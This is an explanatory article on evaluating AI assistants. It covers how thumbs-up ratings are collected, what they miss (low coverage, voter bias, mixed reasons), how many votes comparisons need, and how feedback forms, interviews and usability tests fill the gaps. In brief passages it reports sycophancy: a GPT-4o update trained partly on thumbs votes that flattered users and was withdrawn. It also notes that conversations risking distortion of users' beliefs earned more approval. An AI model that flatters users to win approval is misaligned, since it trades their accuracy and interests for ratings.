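# Evaluating AI assistants with user studies and interviews rather than thumbs-up ratings

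## Thumbs ratings, user studies and interviews

Many AI assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Companies use the votes to judge their assistants and to train the language models behind them. They usually summarize the votes as a thumbs-up rate, the share of votes that are thumbs up. User studies are a slower way to evaluate assistants, in which researchers observe, question or measure people as they use one. In the interviews that form part of this work, researchers ask people for their reasons.

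Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to shorten a letter to her landlord, reads the result and clicks thumbs down. The company learns that she disliked the answer, but not why. The assistant may have copied the lease date wrongly, left the letter too long, added a threat of legal action she never asked for, or made the letter sound cold. Or the letter may be fine, and what annoyed her was a closing remark that her claim to the deposit looks weak. Accuracy, length, tone and keeping to the task are all criteria by which users judge an answer, and each problem would need a different fix, though the remark about the deposit may not need one.

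Companies often keep the conversation along with the vote. Google records the prompts and responses when somebody votes in AI Studio, its site for developers. An engineer could therefore read the tenant's letter and guess the reason for the vote, but couldn't know that the date is wrong without seeing the lease. Sometimes companies intend the button to have several meanings. Replika, a companion chatbot company, tells users to downvote a message if it "didn't make sense, you didn't like it, or something felt off".

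### Where the buttons came from

Thumbs buttons are older than today's chatbots. TiVo, a digital video recorder released in 1999, came to have them on its remote control, and according to TechSpot the votes helped it choose programmes to record automatically. Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs in 2017. Samuelson (2017) reported in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* that the company switched because thumbs drew three times as many ratings as stars in a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of users. The user complaints in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) included heavy criticism of the two thumbs, and people often said they would prefer five stars.

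Many researchers on dialogue systems, the older name for programs that hold a conversation, worked from PARADISE, a 1997 framework that predicts a user's satisfaction from how often the system succeeds and how much time and effort that takes. One example is the assessment of DialPort, a Carnegie Mellon University portal that passed each user on to separate systems for weather, restaurants, bus times and a word game (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2017, *DialPort, Gone Live*). *An Assessment Framework for DialPort*, by Lee, Zhao and colleagues, used 119 dialogues from ten students. The researchers counted sessions and delays in the logs, and two experts marked where the portal chose the wrong system or made an unwelcome suggestion. The researchers combined these figures in a formula for "user satisfaction" that did not include any answers from users.

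In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) argued that dialogue research had concentrated on the agent and neglected the person talking to it. One of their remedies was to put thumbs icons on the web page and ask for the user's opinion of each turn and of the whole dialogue. DialPort's site had such icons by then. The paper credits the idea to a 2017 personal communication from Steve Young, a dialogue researcher at Cambridge. Thumbs were attractive because a click records the user's opinion during the conversation and does not depend on memory afterwards. Somebody may well have put thumbs on a dialogue system earlier (few papers describe commercial products), but this paper is a clear early statement of the case for them.

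In August 2022 Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every message. A thumbs down brought up a menu of five options, which Shuster and colleagues list in *BlenderBot 3* (2022): off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, looks like spam or ads, and other. None of these covers length, so the tenant with the overlong letter would have had to choose "other". The following year *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) used the public's conversations and votes to improve the model.

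### What companies do with the votes

Thumbs votes are mainly used to monitor an assistant after release, compare versions of it, and train it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes all three uses at OpenAI. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving each to a randomly chosen group of users. Staff look at thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use from the test. After the release, they keep watching the feedback for signs of trouble.

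Developers can also use thumbs ratings to train a model. OpenAI scores a model's responses to a prompt with a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Thumbs ratings were one of these signals in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

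Thumbs ratings need to be more informative for training than for monitoring. A sudden drop in the thumbs-up rate is useful for monitoring even if nobody knows what users dislike, because it prompts someone to investigate. Training can go ahead without anyone investigating, and it moves the model toward whatever earned a thumbs up, regardless of why users gave it.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

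A vote is explicit feedback, which Microsoft defines in its guidelines for designers as information that the user intentionally provides to improve the system. Written comments, star ratings and survey answers are also explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is what a company infers from behaviour, such as when the user rephrases a request, copies the answer, asks for another version, or leaves. Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, has logged retries, edits and ended conversations along with star ratings, for use as training data.

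*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that explicit feedback takes more effort from the user than implicit feedback, and users rarely give it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found votes on only about 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant inside Google. The share of answers that receive any vote is called the rating coverage. Implicit feedback is available whether or not the user wants to help.

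With a chatbot, much of it arrives in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme that sorts such reactions into praise and four kinds of complaint:

- rephrasing the request to get a better response;
- pointing out that the response was wrong;
- pointing out the error and saying how to correct it;
- asking for information that the response left out.

A reply such as "no, that's wrong" is called implicit feedback because the user is trying to get a better answer, and the company infers a rating from the remark afterwards. Such replies often contain little information. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, received a list, and sent the same request again with the word "Best" added. Something was wrong with the list, but the message doesn't indicate what.

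Still, a user's next message can carry information that an outside judge lacks. Eskenazi and colleagues tested this by having four of their own team score system responses from 1 to 5, using 30 examples from each of four collections of dialogues. They scored each response first with only the conversation up to that point, and then with the user's next message as well. The raters agreed more on all four collections when they could see the next message. For calls to a Pittsburgh bus information line, agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the next message, they scored the response higher than the user's reaction warranted in 35% of cases and lower in about 19%. However, the raters inferred these reactions themselves, and nobody had asked the users.

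User actions without words are even harder to interpret. A user who leaves may have finished or given up, and one who copies an answer may be about to send it or to show a friend how bad it is. *Feedback + Control*, a guide from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, warns designers that people sometimes click on something to dismiss it or out of passing curiosity, and do not want more of the same.

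### Liking, reasons and benefit

The discussion so far has covered whether users liked an answer, but not why they liked it or whether it helped them. The tenant disliked the remark about her deposit because it was unwelcome, but it may also have saved her the cost of a hopeless claim. If so, the answer she voted down helped her more than one she would have voted up. Nam and colleagues describe the same mismatch among programmers, who may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

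Eskenazi and colleagues suggest that an agent which opens with "How may I help you?" should close with "Have I helped you?" This is a better question than whether the user enjoyed the chat, but the answer is still self-report, meaning what people say about their own experience or performance, whether by vote, survey or interview. A passenger given the wrong bus time will say yes, because they won't discover the mistake until the bus fails to come. Finding out whether the assistant helped requires an outcome measure, which is a measure of what the person achieved, such as the quality of the finished work or the time it took. For factory inspectors who record their readings by voice, Eskenazi and colleagues propose checking whether the worker finished the task correctly and with fewer errors.

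### The main kinds of study

In a moderated usability test, a researcher gives one participant at a time a task and asks them to think aloud while doing it. This shows whether people can complete the task, where they go wrong and what they were thinking when they did. The British government's guide *Using moderated usability testing* tells researchers to stay mostly quiet and to respond to opinions with open questions such as "what makes you say that?" Sessions last 30 to 60 minutes, with a note-taker at each and at most six one-hour sessions a day. Its companion, *Plan user research for your service*, recommends four to eight participants per round, and running more rounds rather than a bigger one. A round therefore takes a day or two of sessions, plus recruiting and analysis. 18F's *Usability testing*, an American government method card, sets a maximum of nine participants, while Frik,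 Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, ran remote sessions with 13 eBay buyers and sellers to try out a new feedback tool.

The Home Office's *Using ‘cooperative usability testing’ with our expert users* (2022) cautions that turning a test into a conversation can affect users' behaviour and make the results less accurate. For example, someone who has to explain every prompt to a stranger may well write better prompts than usual. Giving participants tasks that aren't their own is also a problem. Eskenazi and colleagues reproduce a dialogue in which a paid tester asked for Eritrean food but accepted the system's offer of "any kind of food", which someone who actually wanted Eritrean food would have refused.

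In an interview after use, the person first uses the assistant alone and answers questions afterwards. Somerset Council's research playbook recommends in-depth interviews for learning why people do things in a certain way, and they are the most direct way to learn the reasons behind a vote. Most are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has a fixed list of topics but can follow up on what the person says. The British guidance again suggests four to eight people per round. Researchers commonly allow an hour for each interview, and reading the transcripts properly takes much longer. The drawback is that interviews rely on memory, which the thumbs button was meant to avoid.

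Researchers can use a diary study to learn whether, over several weeks, people come to trust the assistant too much or quietly stop using it for certain jobs. Participants record their experiences as they happen, in words, pictures, audio or video, for up to three months, according to the Government Digital Service's method cards. Clearleft's *What is a diary study?* explains that researchers then usually hold an exit interview with some participants to go through their entries. People get tired of keeping diaries, and according to Inviqa's *Diary study guide*, a drop-out rate of 15 to 20% is normal. The guide advises recruiting about a third more people than the study needs. A team that wants twelve good diaries should sign up sixteen people, expect to lose two or three, and allow for another one or two who hardly use the assistant.

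Observation at work means watching people use the assistant where they normally use it. dxw's *Choosing and using research methods* reserves it for when researchers want to see people with their own data, documents and devices, and how they get round obstacles. A log would show that an employee copied an answer, but an observer would also see her paste it into a spreadsheet, check two figures against an old email and delete the last paragraph, as she does every time. The British guidance recommends four to eight participants here as well, but each visit can take half a day with travel, and the employer has to agree to let a stranger read the screen.

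A survey with several scales lacks that detail, but it shows how common each opinion is and how it differs between groups. Respondents score answers separately for, say, accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. Frik and colleagues cite a large example, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated more than 8,000 conversations with 21 language models on such scales. The ranking of the models varied with the person and the context, and the averages hid the preferences of minority groups. *Plan user research for your service* recommends hundreds of participants for clear findings from a survey. Each participant spends only minutes on it, but whoever designs the survey must already know which criteria to list. If tenants care about unrequested legal threats and no scale covers them, the researchers won't learn this from the survey.

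The last of the main methods is the controlled experiment, which shows whether a change in the assistant caused a change in something the researchers measure. The most common form, the A/B test, also needs at least hundreds of people, which is cheap for a company that already has the users and expensive for anyone who must recruit them. Researchers can also randomly assign people to do a task with or without the assistant and then have someone grade the work blind, which takes graders' time. Random assignment guards against differences between the groups at the start, but it doesn't fix a poor choice of measure. If a company compares two versions by their thumbs-up rates, the experiment measures only how much users liked each version, however many users take part.

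## What a thumbs-up rate measures and what it leaves out

If a company's dashboard shows a thumbs-up rate of 80%, four in five of the answers that users voted on got a thumbs up. This doesn't mean that 80% of users are satisfied, because most answers get no vote and the people who vote may not be typical.

### How many answers get a vote

The fullest published account of coverage comes from Nam and colleagues' study of Cider Chat, the assistant in Google's own programming software. They took logs from nine weeks between March and May 2025, excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, and randomly picked 372 of the remaining developers. Those developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, containing some 36,000 turns, and voted on about 200 turns, or 0.6%. The votes fell in about 120 conversations, so coverage rises to 2% when measured by conversation. Anyone comparing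 coverage between products needs to check what each company counts.

Newer figures for how often users vote are mostly low too. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 thumbs-down votes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant, or 0.16%, and more than 10,000 cases of a user repeating a request in the same sessions. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found votes of either kind on fewer than 2% of the reports produced by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI.

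Users rate a larger share of conversations when they are asked for feedback. The health-data assistant in *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) displayed the question "Was this useful?" beside its thumbs buttons, and users voted on 47 of 354 chats, or 13%. Study participants respond more often than a company can expect the public to. Those in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) had agreed to give feedback after each piece of analysis, and they sent in 96 responses for 111 conversations.

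### Reading the next message instead

To get more out of the conversations themselves, Nam and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, grade each of a developer's follow-up messages on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to misclassify as displeasure. So whenever it graded a message as negative, the researchers had a model remove the pasted text and grade only what the developer had written.

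The method could grade 83% of turns; the rest were opening messages with no answer before them. It graded about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, so roughly 8% carried some signal, more than 13 times as many as had a vote.

Two of the researchers checked the grades by labelling 50 messages from each category by hand. The automatic grade matched their label 75% of the time (85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones). This is decent for a simple method, but neutral messages made up three-quarters of all turns. If a quarter of those expressed pleasure or annoyance, the method missed reactions on about 19% of turns, more than twice as many as it detected.

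Only 32 turns allowed a comparison with the thumbs votes, and on those the two agreed more often than chance would explain. Developers with more negative messages in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to come back in the next four (a correlation of only 0.15).

The method also can't grade the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. The ratio of seven negative messages to one positive isn't a satisfaction rate, because users have to type something to get a correction but can carry on working without replying if they got what they wanted. Even a clear complaint may have a cause other than a poor answer, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* considers two: a badly worded request and a refusal by the model. Nam and colleagues therefore recommend the method more for finding conversations worth reading than for producing a score.

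Written feedback is also scarce outside Google. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which just under 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any, and much of that was no more specific than "wrong".

Haddad and colleagues chose clicks as their main measure of success. Asta's paper-finding tool gives users a list of papers, and users clicked through to a paper on at least 15% of lists. People who clicked were at least as likely to return as people who gave a thumbs up. But a user can learn what she needs from the list and leave without clicking, so a missing click doesn't show that the tool failed.

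### Who votes

Low coverage is a problem mainly because users decide for themselves whether to vote, so the voters aren't a random sample. Pollsters can describe a whole country from a thousand interviews because they choose whom to ask.

A short formula shows how much this can distort the rate. Let *p* be the share of answers that satisfy the user, *r1* the share of satisfied users who vote, and *r2* the share of dissatisfied users who vote. Assume that satisfied voters click thumbs up and dissatisfied ones thumbs down, leaving aside anyone who misunderstands the buttons. Then:

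observed thumbs-up rate = p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1 − p)·r2)

The thumbs-up rate is the number of thumbs up divided by the total number of thumbs up and thumbs down. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers and satisfies the user with 90% of them, and that 0.3% of satisfied users and 1.5% of dissatisfied users vote. The 90,000 good answers get 270 thumbs up, and the 10,000 bad ones get 150 thumbs down. The dashboard shows 270 out of 420, or 64%.

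The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two voting rates. Working backwards, the following shares of satisfied users would all produce a thumbs-up rate of 80%:

| How often dissatisfied users vote, compared with satisfied users | Share of answers that satisfied the user |
|---|---|
| Five times as often | 95% |
| Twice as often | 89% |
| Equally often | 80% |
| Half as often | 67% |
| A fifth as often | 44% |

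Companies seldom know which row they are in, because only the people who didn't vote could tell them. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) suggests that both pleased and annoyed users, not just annoyed ones as is commonly assumed, click a feedback button more often than people with no strong opinion, who are then missing from the results.

There is some evidence that satisfied users can be more likely to leave a rating. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) examined 8,880 customer-service conversations, some with a chatbot and some by phone, from one month at a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated only 537 of them, about 6%. GPT-4.1 estimated every customer's satisfaction from the transcript, and its estimates averaged 3.62 out of 5 for rated conversations and 2.91 for unrated ones.

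That gap may well be too large. The paper is from Dimension Labs, whose product the researchers used for the analysis, and they could check the model's estimates only against customers who had left ratings. The model often scored those customers' conversations too low because the problem was still unsolved, even though the customer didn't mind. One customer whose order had arrived incomplete gave a 5 after the assistant took down the details, but the model had predicted a 2. If customers who left no rating more often had unsolved problems, the model may have underestimated their satisfaction in the same way.

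The logs in *ClinQueryAgent* allow a cruder check that doesn't rely on a model's guess. Users opened the results of their query in 24 of the 29 chats with a thumbs up (83%), 9 of the 18 with a thumbs down (50%), and 64% of the 307 with no vote. The rate for chats with no vote falls between the other two, as we would expect if the silent users were a mix of satisfied and dissatisfied people, but there are too few votes to estimate the proportions.

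People who vote on responses can also differ from other users in ways unrelated to satisfaction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compared 129 people who finished a long survey about chat assistants with 108 who finished only part of it. Daily users made up 81% of those who finished and 29% of those who stopped early. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly, but only 20 of the people who stopped early had rated it, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference.

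A user who gives a thumbs down may still be satisfied overall. In two user surveys, *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found that many people who left a negative comment were satisfied overall. They may have just wanted the problem they mentioned to be fixed.

### When the voters change

The bias in thumbs-up ratings can also change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, including about 43,000 from each full month. The thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. With 43,000 votes a month, chance would shift each rate by less than half a percentage point either way, far too little to explain the rise.

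It's harder to say whether users became more satisfied. The researchers warn that different people may have been voting by the end. For example, as models get better at basic tasks, fewer people have a basic failure to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the votes. Software development shrank as a share of rated conversations over the period. A higher rate also isn't always good news, since conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs or choices got more thumbs up than average.

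A change in the mix of tasks can raise the thumbs-up rate even if no answer improves. Suppose coding conversations get 70% thumbs up and all others get 90%. If coding falls from 60% of the votes to 40%, the overall rate rises from 78% to 82%. A company can guard against this by reporting the rate separately for each kind of task, or by reweighting the votes to match the mix of tasks among all conversations. Reweighting doesn't correct for differences in how often users vote, though, because annoyed users may still vote five times as often as pleased ones within coding conversations.

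In an A/B test, both versions run at the same time with similar users, so the voting rates should be about the same for each, and the version that satisfies more people should get the higher thumbs-up rate. But the difference in thumbs-up rates won't match the difference in satisfaction. With the voting rates from the worked example, raising the share of satisfied users from 90% to 92% raises the thumbs-up rate from 64% to 70%.

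The test fails if the new version changes who votes. A more flattering assistant might prompt satisfied users to vote when they otherwise wouldn't have. If the share of satisfied users who vote went from 0.3% to 0.4%, the thumbs-up rate would rise from 64% to 71% even if no more users were satisfied. So a dashboard should show the number of answers and the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down alongside the rate. In this example, thumbs up would have risen by a third while thumbs down stayed level, which would be a reason to investigate.

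### One click for every criterion

Even if every user voted, the rate would mix their reasons together. Imagine two versions of an assistant that helps tenants write to their landlords, each with 1,000 votes and a thumbs-up rate of 80%. Version A writes short, clear letters but gets dates and sums wrong, and 160 of its 200 thumbs down are from tenants who spotted a mistake. Version B gets the facts right but writes three-page letters, and 160 of its 200 thumbs down are from tenants who wanted one page.

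The two versions have the same thumbs-up rate, but version A's fault is more serious. A tenant can shorten an overlong letter in a few minutes, while a wrong date could cost her the deposit. Some of version A's thumbs up probably came from tenants who never noticed the mistake, whereas everyone notices when a letter is three pages long. If the developers of version A fixed its dates but made its letters longer in the process, the rate might stay at 80% and they might conclude that their work had achieved nothing.

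Users vote for a variety of reasons. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest a main reason for each of 1,000 cases of negative feedback, then grouped the reasons and had people check them. The most common reason was that the answer was too long or repetitive (34%). Others included an unfinished task (25%), a misunderstood request (about 12%) and a factual error (11%). In 1,000 positive cases, the most common main reasons were accuracy (17%) and depth of knowledge (15%). All of these reasons are the model's interpretations of the conversations, and the users never gave their own.

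Such readings call for caution. The same researchers asked three people with years of experience in customer-service call centres to guess whether users had liked or disliked an answer. Each judged conversations from a set of 50, half of them liked and half disliked. They were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time, where random guessing would get 50%. The best of 26 language models was right 75% of the time on a larger set, but missed almost four in ten of the dislikes. If experienced people often can't tell which button a user clicked, their explanations of why the user clicked it must be unreliable too.

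A single vote may lose little if the criteria usually rise and fall together, and Hong and Potteiger's results give this some support. Besides overall satisfaction, their model scored how well the agent had handled the conversation, whether the problem was solved, what the customer thought of the product, and how much effort it had all taken. Adding these scores to the overall one didn't improve the prediction of the customer's own rating. A conversation that scored well on one criterion generally scored well on the others.

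Part of that agreement may come from the method, as they acknowledge, because one model reading one transcript tends to give consistent scores. The exceptions can be the conversations a company most needs to hear about. In about 5% of conversations, the model rated the service as good but satisfaction with the product as low. One customer reported that a product she had bought for 20 years had made her pet very sick. The model gave the agent 5, the product 1 and overall satisfaction 4, so anyone scanning for low overall scores would have missed her complaint.

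### Different users behind one average

An overall thumbs-up rate can hide differences between groups of users, as well as the reasons for their votes. Suppose version C gets 80% thumbs up from every group, while version D gets 90% from native English speakers and 40% from everyone else. If native speakers cast four-fifths of the votes, version D's overall rate is also 80%. Its developers won't discover the problem unless they split the votes by language, and many companies don't know enough about their users to do that.

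PRISM, the 75-country survey that Frik and colleagues cite, addressed this by linking every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which ran in late 2023. Participants wrote the first message of each conversation, rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they liked best. Afterwards they rated that model's first reply on criteria such as fluency, factuality, creativity and fit with their values, and scored how much each criterion had mattered to their choice.

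Before these conversations, participants had also scored how important each criterion was to them in general. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether an assistant should reflect their values, and their scores averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. These scores were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring a particular reply.

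PRISM has limits as a guide to today's assistants. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the complaint that later topped the list in *UXBench*.

Frik and colleagues point to later work on training models to suit individual users instead of an average one. Hong and colleagues found that telling language models to work out what sort of person was asking before guessing the vote raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across five models. The other prompts they tried gave no consistent gain. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had people rate AI answers on political topics with seven questions and a comment in their own words. Its title presents balanced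 approval as the test of neutrality, and an overall average can't show whether approval is balanced.

### How many votes a comparison needs

Small differences in the thumbs-up rate take a surprising number of votes to detect. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two versions is:

votes needed for each version ≈ 16·p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the thumbs-up rate, now as a share of votes, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many votes, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d*. The difference between two rates has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n, where *n* is the number of votes for each version. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. Squaring 2.8 and doubling it gives 15.7, which is rounded to 16 in the formula.

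For a thumbs-up rate of about 80% and the 0.6% coverage at Google, the numbers work out as follows:

| Difference to detect | Votes for each version | Answers for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 256 | about 43,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,024 | about 171,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 6,400 | about 1.07 million |
| 1 percentage point | 25,600 | about 4.3 million |

A company with millions of users can collect these votes in days, but a firm testing an assistant on its own staff usually can't. If the 200 votes in Nam and colleagues' sample had been split evenly between two versions, they would have reliably revealed only differences of about 16 points or more. The 62% thumbs-up rate in *ClinQueryAgent*, from 47 votes, is compatible with a true rate of about 47% to 74%.

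These calculations optimistically assume that every vote is independent, but one person's votes tend to reflect the same tastes. If each voter casts five votes and those votes correlate at 0.3, the company needs 2.2 times as many votes, or about 14,000 for each version, to detect a difference of two points. Extra votes reduce only the error due to chance, so if the voters don't represent all users, collecting more votes from them won't correct that.

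### What the votes are good for

Thumbs ratings still have advantages. They cost almost nothing once the buttons exist, and they keep coming in after every update without a researcher present. Frik and colleagues point out that audits and risk assessments are too slow and expensive to run continuously. Users also vote while doing tasks they care about, whereas a hired rater has to imagine what the user wanted.

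It takes very few votes to detect a sudden fault. If an update breaks the assistant's handling of attached files and the thumbs-up rate drops from 80% to 60%, fewer than a hundred votes on each side of the update are enough to detect the drop. When users vote on 0.6% of answers, that takes about 14,000 answers on each side, which a busy assistant may give within minutes. The biases described above matter less here because the mix of voters seldom changes that much overnight. Investigators will know when the trouble started and can begin with the conversations users voted down.

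The other good use of ratings, even for a small team, is choosing which conversations to read. *ClinQueryAgent* reviews 14 of the responses its users voted down. In one, the assistant had failed to understand a request, and the user explained in a comment that "A 'quick' is a type of document". A developer can identify a problem to fix from a comment like that, but not from 47 votes and a percentage.

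A team that reads only the disliked conversations will get a lopsided picture, so it should also read some that users liked and a random sample of those with no vote. Reading the unrated conversations may take patience because most will be unremarkable, but they contain nearly all the failures. In the worked example, 10,000 of the 100,000 answers left the user dissatisfied, and 9,850 of those got no vote.

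## Asking for reasons inside the product

The easiest way to find out why somebody voted as they did is to ask while the assistant's answer is still on the screen. Many companies do this with a short form. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a design guide from Amazon Web Services, describes the usual version, in which a thumbs down opens a box with a question, a few reasons to tick and an optional space for a comment. It takes the tenant ten seconds to tick "inaccurate" and type "wrong date", and the developers then know what to look for.

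Even a good form can't replace interviews, because a list of reasons, like the scales in a survey, can only cover the criteria its designers already thought of. A comment box only partly makes up for that.

### What the forms contain

For their eBay study, Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Amazon's shopping assistant and eBay's own tools. Of these, 32 had a feedback tool for the AI feature. Almost all of the 32 invited complaints, but fewer invited praise or asked for it in as much detail. The lists of reasons always covered output quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only some covered bias, offensive content or other harm. A few options, such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", would puzzle most users. The inspection dates from around March 2025, so some forms will have changed since.

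The researchers then had 24 eBay employees, including product managers, designers, engineers and legal staff, assess 12 of the tools. Each employee watched recordings of three tools in use and scored them on 11 points, such as how easy it was to find the feedback button. Chatbots and shopping tools scored about the same. The written comments are more useful than the scores. Employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and some were surprised that clicking a reason immediately submitted the form. They also thought an "Other" option without a text box would make the company look interested only in predictable answers.

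In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argue that such forms influence what users report. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, most of them recruited because they had given feedback before, so the results don't show how common feedback is among all users. Of the 526, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe a problem with their own kind of task, or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were their least common motive.

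Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the interface. Each user reported alone and couldn't revise a comment after sending it, and ChatGPT had no way for users to discuss an answer with each other. The tick boxes followed a framework from AI developers, who wanted models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". By May 2024, a list of categories had replaced the open comment box that appeared after a thumbs down.

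Their survey can't test this explanation, because everyone in it used the same interface. Perhaps people came across more wrong answers than unethical ones. The researchers acknowledge that interviews or observation could reveal more about how users understand the buttons.

### What 13 users made of a form

Frik and colleagues ran such sessions for their own prototype, which had thumbs, eight reasons for a thumbs down and a comment box. In one-hour video calls, 13 eBay buyers and sellers each watched a clip of an AI feature and imagined a specific failure, such as inaccurate or offensive output. They then showed the researcher how they would report it to eBay, thinking aloud. Afterwards the researchers showed them other versions of the form.

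Users readily used the thumbs to report unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When the problem seemed serious or technical, some skipped the thumbs and looked in menus for a "Report" option or customer support. Others expected to report the problem to the chatbot itself. They thought the thumbs were a simple poll and didn't realize that a click would open a form. If this is common, thumbs votes undercount the worst failures, and a company that sees few votes about harmful answers can't conclude that there were few such answers.

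Users also disagreed about what they were rating with the thumbs. Even with a single generated item on the screen, some thought they were rating that item and others the whole feature. The confusion was worse when the assistant produced a text and a set of recommended listings together. A company would attribute all of these votes to the specific answer, including those from people who were fed up with the feature as a whole.

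Five-star ratings didn't help. Users found it unclear what the stars covered, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". Netflix users, by contrast, often wanted their stars back, but choosing a film is a different task from judging a paragraph of text. A two-star rating also gives no more information about the user's reason than a thumbs down does.

Most users liked having a list of reasons and found eight a manageable number. Several thought eBay would be more likely to act on feedback that combined a tick, for sorting, with a comment for the details. The wording caused more trouble:

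- Most users didn't realize that they could choose more than one reason, and replacing the buttons with tick boxes only partly solved this.
- They took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, which isn't what the designers had in mind.
- They doubted that they could recognize a legal or privacy violation.
- "Not what I was looking for" seemed to add nothing to a thumbs down, whereas "Left out important info" described an actual fault.
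- Some thought a box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the list.

These sessions are good evidence about whether people understand a form, but not about whether they would fill it in. The problems were imaginary, a researcher was watching, and each person received $50. Five of the 13 participants used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay also funded the research and employs two of the four authors, although the outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests.

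### A list counts what is on it

The best evidence against relying on a list comes from political polling. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters put the same question to voters in two ways: which one issue had mattered most to their choice? Some heard five options and could name another if they wished, while others answered in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the results:

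| Answer | With a list of five | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| Something not on the list | 8% | 43% |

Letting people name something else made little difference. Most people whose own answer would have been off the list apparently picked something on it, and people chose each of the five issues at least slightly more often when the pollster read it out.

Something similar could happen to the company behind the tenants' assistant. Suppose its form lists accuracy, length, tone and "Other", and the most common fault is a threat of legal action that nobody requested. Some tenants will tick "tone" because a threat sounds harsh, some will tick "accuracy" because they have no plans to sue, and others will close the form. The company sees a problem with tone and trains the assistant to write more gently, but its letters still threaten legal action.

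These tenants could explain in a comment box, but they may skip it. People skip open questions more often than questions with a list of answers because writing takes more effort. On Pew's panel of American adults, the share who skip an open question ranges from 3% to just over 50%, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Somebody halfway through writing a letter has less patience than these panelists, who agreed to take surveys. When a user does leave a comment, nobody can ask what they meant.

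A list of reasons is still useful for counting. Once interviews have shown that tenants object to threats they didn't ask for, the company can add that reason to the form and easily count how often it comes up among thousands of votes. Pew Research Center describes researchers who first ask open questions in a small pilot study and then turn the most common answers into a list.

### Why users explain so little in the chat

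Users can also give their reasons by typing a correction into the chat. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations for such feedback. It found feedback in 12.8% of them, with about 13,600 conversations showing dissatisfaction and 5,400 showing satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of just under 4% from the same project, but that is a share of a much larger collection. Both percentages are rough. On a sample of 50 conversations, GPT-4's agreement with human experts about dissatisfaction was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect, and the experts agreed with each other only slightly more (0.54).

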